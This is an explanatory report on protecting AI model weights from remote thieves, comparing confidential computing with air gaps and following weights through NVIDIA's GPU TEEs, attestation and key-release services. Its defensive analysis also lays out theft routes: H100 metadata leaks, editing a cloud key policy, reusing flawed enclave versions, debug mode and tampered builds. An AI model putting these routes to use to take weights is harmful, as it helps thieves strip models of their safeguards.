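# Confidential computing and encrypted weights compared with physical air-gapping

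## Model weights, remote attackers and the two defences

Confidential computing and air-gapping are two ways to protect an AI model's weights from thieves who work over a network. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. An air gap removes every network connection between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. Confidential computing leaves the machines connected but keeps the weights encrypted except inside hardware that is isolated from the rest of the server and can prove which software it runs. Commercial models usually reach their users over the internet, which a strict air gap rules out, so their developers have a practical reason to ask whether confidential computing could replace an air gap.

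### What a thief gains from one copy

A language model answers a prompt by putting numbers through a long series of multiplications. The model's architecture is the layout of those operations, and its weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers used in them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

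Such a model is expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated cost of under half a cent to process a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with a finished model. A thief avoids the training cost but still needs computers and a description of the architecture, which RAND thinks the structure of the weights may reveal. The developer then cannot monitor or restrict what the thief does with the model. Jang adds in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the thief can remove its safety measures and retrain it for harmful purposes.

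An attacker needs only one copy of a model's weights, because the copy works as well as the original and nobody can recall it. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. RAND based this count on press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Model weights form a single digital object, so a thief can take all of them at once, but an operator can also concentrate the defence on a few machines. By contrast, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes the techniques and design knowledge behind the weights as spread over source code, documents, conversations and human expertise, with some of it short enough to pass on in a brief chat.

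The size of the weights also helps the operator. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief would need about four and a half hours to copy it out at one gigabit per second, and about six months at one megabit per second. RAND therefore counts the size of frontier models as an advantage in detecting or preventing theft, and recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the systems storing them.

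### Where the weights lie readable

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest on a disk, data in transit across a network, and data in use by a processor. Ordinary encryption protects the first two well, but it does not protect data in use, because an ordinary processor can only multiply the numbers once they are decrypted. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting them, would remove this problem in principle, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models require.

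The gap is easiest to see by following the weights when a model goes into service:

1. The weights start as files on a disk or in cloud storage, where encryption protects them.
2. A server fetches the files over the data-centre network, where encryption protects them again.
3. The server decrypts them into the memory of its central processor (CPU).
4. The CPU passes them to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the heavy arithmetic, and they stay readable in GPU memory while the model runs. A large model may occupy many GPUs, which exchange data over fast links of their own.

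Training exposes the weights for longer because the processors compute them and hold them in memory throughout. The finished weights are then stored unencrypted in the developer's own storage unless training took place in protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about this copy and about insecure backups, either of which a thief could steal instead of attacking the well-guarded copy.

Several layers of software can read a server's memory while it is running. Jang lists the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs and separates the virtual machines on one server) and the cloud provider's administrative tools. These layers, the firmware and the server itself make up the host. Someone who takes over one of these layers can read the weights from memory even if the disk and network encryption work.

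### How a trusted execution environment is meant to close the gap

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area that the hardware isolates from the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of a TEE. Even the operating system's kernel cannot access its memory. Debugging tools, which would otherwise let an administrator watch or alter a running program, do not work inside it. It can also produce attestation, a hardware-signed report identifying the device and software that are running.

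Attestation connects the isolation to the encryption. When the TEE starts, the system computes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the software it has loaded, and the hardware signs them with a secret attestation key. The signed hashes go to a key management service, which stores the decryption key for the weights. If the signature is genuine and the hashes match software that the model's owner has approved, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only this TEE can open. The weights then become readable inside the TEE, while the host handles only ciphertext.

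For AI, the TEE has to cover the GPU as well as the CPU. Jang points out that a CPU-only TEE leaves the weights exposed to anyone who can read GPU memory, and that the first GPU with its own protections, NVIDIA's H100, shipped with them only in 2023.

Backers of confidential computing do not promise complete safety. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that promotes the technology, describes a set of capabilities whose benefit grows with how deeply an operator builds them into servers, networks and applications. The goal in the consortium's threat model, as quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, is to make an attack through the platform no longer "economically or logically viable". A state's intelligence service, however, can afford attacks that a criminal cannot. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, wants decryption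 tied to attestation but concludes that confidential computing cannot secure an entire system on its own.

A TEE is hard to secure partly because it shares a machine with software its owner does not trust. This exposes it to side channels, which are unintended signals from which an observer can infer a secret. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists execution time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions as examples. An observer can use these signals even if the program holding the secret is not designed to leak it and has no bug in the usual sense.

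### What counts as an air gap

In the strict sense, an air-gapped system has no network connection to outside networks. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) sets two conditions: the two systems have no physical connection, and data move between them only by hand, under human control, giving the example of a person carrying a disk across a room. CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, repeats the definition from a glossary for national-security systems. The word "physical" leaves it somewhat unclear whether Wi-Fi is excluded. On a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for web certificates, one participant proposed adding "or wirelessly" (quoted in a reply by Josefowitz, 2022, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*).

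Even a strict air gap lets data through. People have to carry software updates and training data in and results out, and a disk that brings in an update can also bring in malicious code. Without a network, that code can still send stolen data out through a covert channel, a hidden path out of the system. NIST describes a covert channel as one that two cooperating parties use to pass information against the system's security policy. It differs from a side channel in that the sender transmits the information deliberately.

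Vendors and even security specialists use "air gap" more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists logical and cloud air gaps beside physical ones but describes them as less secure. A logical gap leaves the cable in place and relies on software to keep traffic apart. A network whose firewall blocks nearly all traffic is also logically gapped, and a wrong rule or a flaw in the firewall can reopen the connection. Huntress' *What is Air Gap Security?* counts one-way gateways, known as data diodes, as "electronic air gaps". A diode that points inwards lets updates in and stops weights from leaving by that route, while one that points outwards would let the weights out. Either way, data cross automatically, which Shirey's definition excludes.

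The loosest use of "air-gapped" that matters for AI is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which drafts requirements for resisting the most capable states. The draft calls its network air-gapped because it has no connection to external networks, yet the network may span several sites, joined by links that pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. The security of those links depends on cryptography and the devices that perform it, and the draft leaves open whether long-distance links can withstand a state at all. The draft also calls the network's "Weight Enclaves" air-gapped. These are isolated areas that hold the most sensitive models, but other machines on the network can send them requests and receive answers over an interface with a hard cap on outbound bandwidth. By Shirey's definition, a Weight Enclave has no air gap,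 though its narrow and heavily guarded connection may still be a good defence.

RAND assumes that frontier models normally have to be available online, and it exempts production use when it calls for keeping weights in a completely isolated network. A developer can put stored weights and some research behind a strict air gap, but cannot run a public chatbot there.

### Four positions an attacker may hold

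A remote attacker works only through networks and software, without touching the hardware, but can do so from several positions. Shirey's glossary separates outside attacks, by unauthorised people, from inside attacks, by people who misuse their access. Confidential computing needs a finer division. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* explains that Linux kernel developers traditionally worried about hostile programs running on top of the kernel and a limited set of outsiders reaching it through networks or hardware ports. Confidential computing adds attacks from the layers beneath the kernel. For model weights, it is useful to distinguish four positions.

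An attacker outside the network can send traffic to whatever the operator exposes, try stolen passwords, or trick an employee into opening a file. A strict air gap leaves him nothing to connect to, so he must find someone or something to carry his code across.

An attacker **in control of the host** commands the operating system or hypervisor of the server running the model. The attacker may be an intruder or an administrator at the cloud company. Disk and network encryption no longer help here, and TEEs are designed to defend against this kind of attacker.

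**An attacker can run code inside the protected environment**, either within the TEE or on a machine behind the air gap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several routes into a TEE, including a bug in how its program reads incoming data and a compromised build system that adds malicious code to the approved software. Attestation does not protect against such a bug, because it confirms that the approved program is running even if that program contains the bug.

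Someone with physical access to the hardware can open the server and attach probes, or place an interposer (a small circuit board) between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models for AI chips exclude physical attacks. Physical access can also help a remote attacker. If someone extracts an attestation key from a chip, an accomplice elsewhere may be able to use it to forge attestation reports and request the key to the weights over the network.

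A remote attacker can reach any of these positions except the last.

### Two assumptions and one question

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model for confidential computing, the attacker may control every machine in the system outside the TEE, every network resource and the storage holding the encrypted weights. The attacker can therefore copy the encrypted weights at any time, and the defence depends on their never obtaining the key or a way into the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may keep the encrypted weights until a stolen key or a breakthrough in code-breaking lets them read the file, so the defence has to hold for years.

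An operator who relies on an air gap removes the outside network connection but trusts the machines, software and people inside. Malicious code that crosses the gap may have access to unencrypted weights, with no attestation to defeat. The attacker must still move terabytes out of a facility that has no outside connection.

An operator can use both defences, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for network isolation and protected AI chips together. Whether confidential computing can *replace* an air gap is a narrower question. If an operator connected a strictly air-gapped model's machines to a network and put the weights in TEEs instead, would a remote attacker gain a workable path to a usable copy?

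Whether confidential computing can replace an air gap may depend on the attacker. RAND ranks attackers in five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and sets a security level for each. It recommends confidential computing from the fourth level and adds a completely isolated network at the fifth, so in 2024 RAND did not treat confidential computing as a sufficient substitute for isolation against the strongest states.

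## How trusted execution on GPUs works

A model's weights are in GPU memory while it runs, so confidential computing can replace an air gap only if it protects them there from an attacker who controls the host. NVIDIA's design is the one to examine because in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study, the researchers knew of no other trusted execution environment for accelerators that was entering large-scale use. Outsiders find the design hard to check because NVIDIA publishes overviews and some driver code but keeps the firmware and much of the software closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the system on an H100 by recording the traffic between its open and closed parts.

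### The processor's half of the design

An NVIDIA GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on the server's CPU to form a useful TEE. Intel supports these virtual machines with TDX, and AMD supports them with SEV-SNP. The CPU gives each one its own memory key, and circuits in the memory controller encrypt data written to the memory chips and decrypt data read back. The host can start, pause or destroy the virtual machine, but it should not be able to read the virtual machine's memory.

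Disks and network cards fit this scheme easily because the virtual machine can encrypt data before sending it to them, and they only have to store or forward the ciphertext. But a GPU has to compute on plaintext, and the host can access the PCIe bus that connects it to the CPU. NVIDIA therefore had to build a second protected area, on the GPU, and an encrypted channel between it and the virtual machine.

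The virtual machine holds the weights in readable form before they reach the GPU, and it runs the driver that configures the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that whoever compromises the virtual machine also undermines the protection on the GPU. The attacker would not need to break the GPU's defences, since the virtual machine has the keys for the channel and can order the GPU to send the weights back. Researchers have published many flaws in both AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines, and each of these flaws also weakens the protection on the GPU.

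### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

An administrator turns on confidential mode by changing a setting stored on the GPU, and the change takes effect at the next reset. A hostile host can leave the mode off, so the owner of the weights must verify the GPU's state before releasing the decryption key.

The GPU then goes through **secure boot**. It contains several small controllers, each of which runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources. A third controller, SEC2, verifies commands and erases memory, among other security tasks. Some of this firmware arrives with the driver and passes through memory that the host can alter. The controller copies it into the GPU and checks the signature before running it, so a host that swaps the file can stop the GPU from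 starting but cannot get its own code to run.

Next comes a **handshake** between the driver in the virtual machine and the GPU System Processor. They use SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices, and a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties arrive at the same secret even though an eavesdropper sees every message they send. From this secret they derive the session keys. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on the H100:

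- six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor;
- six protect traffic with SEC2;
- 32 belong to the eight copy engines, the units that move data in and out of the GPU. Each engine has separate keys for each direction, and for applications and the operating system's kernel.

The GPU also sets aside most of its memory as a **protected region**. In normal operation, an administrator on the host can read GPU memory and the control registers (small memories that hold settings and status) through windows on the PCIe bus. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks this access to the protected region and hides most of the registers. Inside the GPU, once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, it can no longer access memory outside it, and the copy engines encrypt any data they move out of the region.

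Remote attackers can also reach a server's hardware through the baseboard management controller, a small computer with its own network connection that lets technicians control the whole machine. According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), confidential mode blocks this controller from reaching a user's data and leaves it only general information about the card's health. The mode also disables the debugging port and the performance counters, whose readings might reveal what the GPU is computing.

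### One block of weights, from disk to GPU

With both halves running, a block of weights takes the following route:

1. The host reads the encrypted block from disk and passes it to the virtual machine. In the design that NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes, software unpacks model files only inside the virtual machine, so the host never handles a readable copy.
2. The virtual machine, which has received the model's decryption key after attestation, decrypts the block. Programs inside it see plaintext, while the memory chips hold ciphertext under the virtual machine's own memory key.
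3. The GPU cannot read this private memory. NVIDIA's software therefore encrypts the block again, this time with a session key, and puts it in a staging buffer (or "bounce buffer"), a piece of ordinary memory that the host can also read.
4. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the block over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region.
5. The compute engines read the plaintext weights from GPU memory and multiply with them.

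The block is therefore readable only in the virtual machine and the protected region of the GPU. It stays encrypted while it passes between them through the parts of the system that the host controls.

NVIDIA encrypts data moving between the CPU and GPU with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that adds a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect changes. Each message also uses a new number, the initialisation vector, so that the same plaintext encrypts differently every time. Both ends keep their own count of these numbers. If the host records a message and sends it again later, its number no longer matches the GPU's count and the GPU rejects it.

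Heavy use of one key reduces the cipher's safety margin, so the software should replace keys periodically. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) listed key replacement as unsupported on Blackwell GPUs and in the eight-GPU mode of Hopper. For the Hopper mode, it warned that an attacker with full control of the system could collect ciphertext and try to break it, and it advised users to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. No one is known to have recovered weights this way, but a thief who can store ciphertext for years benefits from any weakness in how the keys were used.

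A larger gap in the evidence is that steps 3 and 4 rest partly on NVIDIA's word. The part of CUDA (NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs) that sends weights to the GPU is closed software. Outsiders can examine this path less than any other, although it is the one that matters most to a thief of weights. Gu and colleagues saw the software collect the expected session keys and call encryption functions, and they inferred the rest from what a secure design would require.

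### How the GPU proves what it is

The handshake gives the virtual machine a private channel to some device. Attestation has to show that the device is a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, running firmware that NVIDIA has approved.

The proof starts with a secret that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture, the Device Identity Key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host. At start-up, the GPU combines the identity key with measurements (hashes) of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. The identity key authenticates the attestation key by signing its certificate.

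A program called a verifier then examines this evidence. It can run inside the virtual machine or on a server elsewhere. Gu and colleagues traced what the local version does:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates, which leads from the attestation key through the chip's identity and two intermediate certificates to NVIDIA's root certificate. The driver supplies the root certificate along with the intermediate ones, and a tampered driver could supply a false one, so the verifier substitutes its own copy.
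2. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests the attestation report from the GPU and checks the signature. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for the driver and firmware versions named in the report, and compares every record with them. One mismatch is enough for the GPU to fail.

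If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and the driver accepts work only after that. NVIDIA also runs a remote service that checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's. Neither report is sufficient by itself. The owner's key management service can use the combined result to determine whether to release the key to the weights.

Attestation shifts trust from the cloud provider to NVIDIA, which signs the firmware, issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and decides which chips to revoke. Anyone able to sign both firmware and reference values as NVIDIA could make a compromised GPU pass every check.

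The check also protects only customers who run it. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but re-enables the performance counters. In this mode, the GPU starts out marked as ready. The attestation report identifies the mode and the check fails, but a customer who skipped attestation could run a workload without noticing anything wrong.

### What still leaks on the H100

Gu and colleagues took the position of an attacker who controls the host and looked for weaknesses. Their server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, and they assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, replaced some libraries with modified versions to observe the closed-source software, and read the staging buffers from the hypervisor.

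They first tested the firewall. A program on the host read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads (roughly 333,000 fields) returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 fields (0.02%) still returned a value. The firewall clearly works, but NVIDIA has not published what most of the remaining fields do. The scan also tested only reading, so it doesn't show what a host could achieve by writing to those fields.

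The researchers then identified six paths by which data pass between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Data path | What it carries | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Management commands and replies | Contents encrypted; queue positions, sequence numbers and message lengths in plaintext |
| Memory transfers through the GPU System Processor | Small blocks of data | Contents encrypted; timing separates large transfers from small ones |
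| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | Contents encrypted; a visible counter shows that a fault has occurred |
| Unified virtual memory | Commands that move pages between CPU and GPU memory | Most commands encrypted; queue pointers and completion signals of the set-up channel exposed |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase freed GPU memory | Orders signed but readable; completion signals unprotected |
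| CUDA | Weights, other user data and program code | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The command path has the most visible leak. Gu and colleagues matched its traffic against a list of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. The host cannot read a command's contents, but the plaintext header shows when the driver sends it and how long it is, and the host can often identify the type of a long message. The host can also change the pointers that mark the next command in the queue, which could make the GPU skip commands, repeat them or run them out of order. NVIDIA's signatures and tags still prevent the host from writing its own commands.

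The timing signal is cruder. The team recorded 4,394 transfers of 8 to 4,096 bytes through the GPU System Processor over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of up to 256 bytes took about the same time because the fixed overhead of the request dominated, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer can therefore tell a large transfer from a small one without seeing the contents of either.

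The researchers recovered no session key and no plaintext weights on any path. An observer could use the leaks they found to tell that something happened, roughly how much data was involved and sometimes which kind of command it was. A thief might learn from this when a model is loading, or something about how its operator runs it, but these signals carry too little information to extract terabytes of weights.

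Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers reconstructed deep-learning models running on unprotected GPUs by recording traffic on memory and PCIe buses. Encrypting those buses makes this kind of theft harder.

The host's ability to interfere is more worrying than what it can see. For example, a false completion signal might lead the driver to treat memory as erased when it is not. The firewall would still keep the host from reading that memory, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit the error. Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate such a chain of flaws, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA with proposed fixes, mainly encrypting the metadata and evening out the timing. But attackers often combine small weaknesses, and the findings on the five paths examined do not show that the path carrying the weights is secure.

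Researchers have also attacked the GPU's own hardware, extracting information from NVIDIA GPUs through shared caches and flaws in the isolation between users. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* warned that known GPU vulnerabilities might lead to breaches on the H100 as well. Most of these attacks require the attacker and the victim to share a GPU. NVIDIA's confidential modes give each GPU to a single virtual machine, so an attacker would first have to get inside that machine.

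### What NVIDIA does not promise

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several threats that its confidential computing does not cover. A remote attacker could exploit three of them: bugs in the inference software inside the virtual machine, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release system, and side channels. The list also includes a malicious virtual machine image from the model's owner, applications that log sensitive data, and physical attacks. The host can also shut down the server, but this does not expose the weights.

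NVIDIA's documents differ on physical attacks. The threat model excludes all of them, while Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated" ones and promise protection against "basic" ones, by which they mean interposers on the PCIe bus or on the CPU's memory. An operator who relies on their white paper may therefore expect protection against attacks that the threat model excludes.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

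The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which Blackwell and then Rubin followed. The main differences concern the links between chips.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (NVL72 rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Plaintext behind a firewall | No confirmation of encryption from NVIDIA | No confirmation of encryption from NVIDIA |
| Link to the CPU | Encrypted by software, through staging buffers | Same, with hardware link encryption to follow | Encrypted |
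| Links between GPUs | Plaintext in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted by hardware | Encrypted |
| GPUs in one protected environment | One, or all eight in a server | One, or up to eight | 72 |

**GPU memory.** Published descriptions conflict on whether these GPUs encrypt their main memory (HBM). Spheron, a GPU rental company, claims that the H100 encrypts every write to HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100's HBM is unprotected and that the next generation encrypts it.

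Spheron is wrong about the H100, whose HBM holds plaintext. NVIDIA relies on this memory being inside the same package as the processor, where an interposer cannot easily reach it. NVIDIA's own documents do not support the claim of encryption for Blackwell. The August 2025 release notes mention encrypted memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the package. The B200 entry does not mention it. Nertney and Mandakolathur briefly mention keys for "GPU memories", but the phrase is too vague to settle the matter.

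This uncertainty matters less when the attacker is remote. Encrypting HBM would help against someone who opens the package and probes the connections inside it. The firewall and access rules protect against malicious software on the host, whether or not the memory is encrypted.

NVIDIA's GPUs exchange data over fast connections called NVLink. On Hopper, encrypting this traffic would mean sending it through the copy engines, which would slow it down. NVIDIA instead created Protected PCIe, a mode that treats NVLink as trusted and leaves its traffic unencrypted. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a respondent confirmed that a physical attacker could read this traffic, though suitable probes for a proprietary link may be hard to obtain.

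A remote attacker would have to take over one of the GPUs or the switches between them. Protected PCIe makes this harder by including the switches in attestation and by assigning all eight GPUs and all four switches to one virtual machine, so no other customer shares the links.

Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the feature arrived later than the marketing suggested. The white paper of August 2025 described virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, while that month's release notes allowed only one. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that a system of eight B200s worked with a newer driver. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its container software now list both the B200 and the B300 for multi-GPU use.

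A large model may not fit on even eight GPUs. A one-trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, while eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold only 640 gigabytes. The operator would need at least four such servers, each with its own confidential virtual machine, and would have to protect the traffic between them. Network cards usually can read GPU memory directly, but this is not allowed according to the August 2025 release notes, so data leaving a server have to go back through the virtual machine, which can encrypt them for the network.

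Rubin is meant to remove this problem for all but the largest models. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one security domain, and Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system encrypts data on its high-speed links. WWT's reprint of an NVIDIA post gives a figure of up to 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU, so the rack could hold about 20 terabytes. Gu and colleagues tested only a single H100, so the evidence for protection at this scale still comes from NVIDIA's own statements.

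**The link to the CPU.** Many of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found come from the staging buffers. Programmers had to adapt each kind of traffic separately, and they sometimes left metadata unprotected. Newer standards would let the hardware encrypt the whole PCIe link and let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly. NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first GPU capable of this, but Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's 590-series driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for the link encryption only in February 2026.

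Direct access requires the virtual machine to trust the GPU with its own memory. The link encryption has also had flaws. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, warned that an attacker with physical or low-level access to the link could make a receiver accept outdated or corrupted data. Manufacturers can fix this in firmware. The warning does not describe a way to read the weights.

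### Other accelerators and designs without a trusted CPU

The findings on the H100 do not carry over to Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or AMD's GPUs, which have their own firmware, memory and links. As with the H100, a developer who wants to keep weights on them needs to know where the weights are in plaintext, what the host can read or change, and who signs the firmware and the attestation reports, and none of this follows from a statement that a chip supports confidential computing.

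Researchers had worked on protected GPUs for years before the H100, mostly without being able to change the chips. Graviton (2018) modified the part of the GPU that processes commands, but the design could be tested only in emulation. HIX (2019) changed the connection between CPU and GPU but left the PCIe bus and GPU memory open to physical attacks. SAGE and Honeycomb required no new hardware. SAGE used a small TEE on an Intel CPU to check what a GPU was running, and Honeycomb analysed GPU programs for forbidden behaviour before loading them. Gu and colleagues note that designers have had more freedom with other AI chips, such as neural processing units (NPUs), whose hardware is easier to customise.

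Ascend-CC, a research design for Huawei's Ascend NPUs, departs furthest from NVIDIA's approach because it does not trust the host's CPU. The weights stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, so a flaw in Intel's or AMD's confidential virtual machines, which are the largest dependency in NVIDIA's design, would not expose them. But the accelerator has to do more of the security work, including checking the tasks that an untrusted host sends it, and its firmware becomes the main target for attackers.

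## How weights are encrypted and who can obtain the key

A TEE starts without any secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to make the program inside it a generic loader, because anyone with a copy of the program can extract a key stored in it. The loader therefore has to request the key to the weights each time it starts. A remote attacker who obtains that key can decrypt a stolen copy of the weights on their own computers, however secure the operator's chips are.

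### Two keys for one set of weights

Operators commonly protect large files with **envelope encryption**, which uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a key encryption key encrypts ("wraps") the data key. Storage holds the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key. The key encryption key stays in a key management service, which uses it on request but does not reveal it.

This is practical because the service handles only D, typically 32 bytes long, while the terabytes of weights stay in ordinary storage. To replace K, the operator wraps D again instead of re-encrypting the model.

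Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that envelope encryption also makes decryption depend on authorisation under the service's policy instead of knowledge of a key. An engineer can no longer leak K by pasting it into a script. But anyone who can satisfy or rewrite the policy can obtain D, which is enough to decrypt the file.

### How the service releases the data key

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the service sends D only to a TEE that has proved what it is running:

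1. The TEE generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key stays in its protected memory.
2. It asks the hardware for an attestation report that includes the public key. The hardware signs this key together with the hashes of the loaded software.
3. The TEE sends the report and the wrapped data key to the key management service. The traffic passes through the host, since the TEE has no network connection of its own.
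4. The service checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved software.
5. It unwraps D with K, encrypts D to the public key in the report and sends it back.
6. The TEE recovers D with its private key and decrypts the weights.

A hostile host can read every message in this exchange without learning D. If the host replaces the public key with its own, the hardware's signature no longer matches. If it resends an old report, the service replies with a copy of D that only the original TEE can open. In careful designs, the service also issues a random challenge that the report must contain, which lets the service reject old reports.

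The exchange is fast enough that an operator who loads a model and then runs it for days would not notice the delay. Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, quotes measurements by Markus Rudy, a developer of the confidential-computing product Contrast. Setting up an encrypted connection and delivering a report took a median of 140 milliseconds with AMD's technology and 1,020 with Intel's, and verifying the Intel report took another 340 milliseconds.

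However, the hashes may cover less than the owner expects. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across many servers. The company's attestation reports cover a whole virtual machine as it was at launch and omit programs that start later. Two different programs on one machine therefore present identical reports, and a service that relied on the reports alone would give either program the other's secrets. Confidential AI had to add a separate identity for each program. With this design, even the approved program gets no key if someone starts it with different arguments.

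### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the service.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Often has built-in support for checking TEEs | The provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account, can change the policy |
| A server that the model's owner runs | An intruder in the cloud account cannot edit the policy | The owner must build and secure the service, and requests cross an outside network |
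| Inside the TEE | The key originates in the TEE and never leaves it | The same engineering work, plus the problem of keeping the key through a restart |

The first option is the most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic use Amazon's cloud to show how it can fail. In their example, an attacker takes over the administrator account of a company that stores its model there. He finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which key protects them. The key's policy allows only the approved TEE to decrypt, so he adds himself to the policy. The key service then decrypts the weights for him.

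The attacker started outside the network and needed one login, which he might have obtained by deceiving an employee, taking over a workstation or finding a leaked access token. He did not have to break a cipher, forge an attestation report or touch a server with a TEE. If an operator uses the provider's key service, the weights are therefore only as secure as the accounts that can edit that service's policy.

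The operator can reduce this risk by letting very few people edit the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a TEE needs to load the weights. Logging is the weaker of these two measures because a thief needs only one successful request and may already have D by the time someone reads the log.

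Running the service on the owner's server removes the cloud administrator from the chain, but an intruder who takes over that server may be able to use its keys. The owner also has to write software that verifies attestation correctly, and specialists have made serious mistakes in such software. *Contrast's unauthenticated recovery allows Coordinator impersonation* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2025) describes a flaw in the Coordinator, the part of Contrast that checks programs against an approved list. An attacker could set up a Coordinator that passed validation but used a secret seed the attacker had chosen, and under some conditions could then impersonate the real one.

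A second flaw let a malicious host give the virtual machine a specially prepared encrypted disk, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *Contrast has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used* (2025). The virtual machine would accept the disk and write secrets to it under a key that the attacker already knew. This would be less of a risk for a TEE that only reads finished weights than for one that saves new weights during training.

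RAND's two highest security levels in effect require the third option, a key service inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is hard to build on some current systems because the TEE has no permanent storage of its own. One workaround is a TEE that never shuts down and holds the key in encrypted memory. The operator would need several such machines, because otherwise a power failure could lock the owner out of the weights.

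### Genuine reports from the wrong software

A key service relies on the owner's list of approved programs, so it can work correctly and still release D to software that an attacker can exploit.

If the owner finds a flaw in version 1 of the loader and installs version 2 but leaves version 1 on the list, an attacker who controls a host can still start version 1 in a real TEE. The TEE sends a genuine report and receives D. The attacker then uses the known flaw to run his own code inside the TEE, where the weights are readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" ("enclave" is another name for a TEE). The owner can prevent it by removing a flawed version from the list immediately, even if some servers still depend on it.

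**Debug mode** causes a similar problem because it re-enables the debugging tools that a TEE normally blocks. A policy must therefore not allow keys to be released to a TEE in debug mode. Otherwise, Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that an attacker can probably also decrypt the weights outside a TEE.

A compromised build system is harder to detect because the attacker can alter the program during the build, even if the source code is clean. The owner then approves the hash of the altered program, and every later attestation check succeeds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk whose speakers found that build tools for Intel's SGX, an earlier TEE technology, were downloaded over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced the tools.

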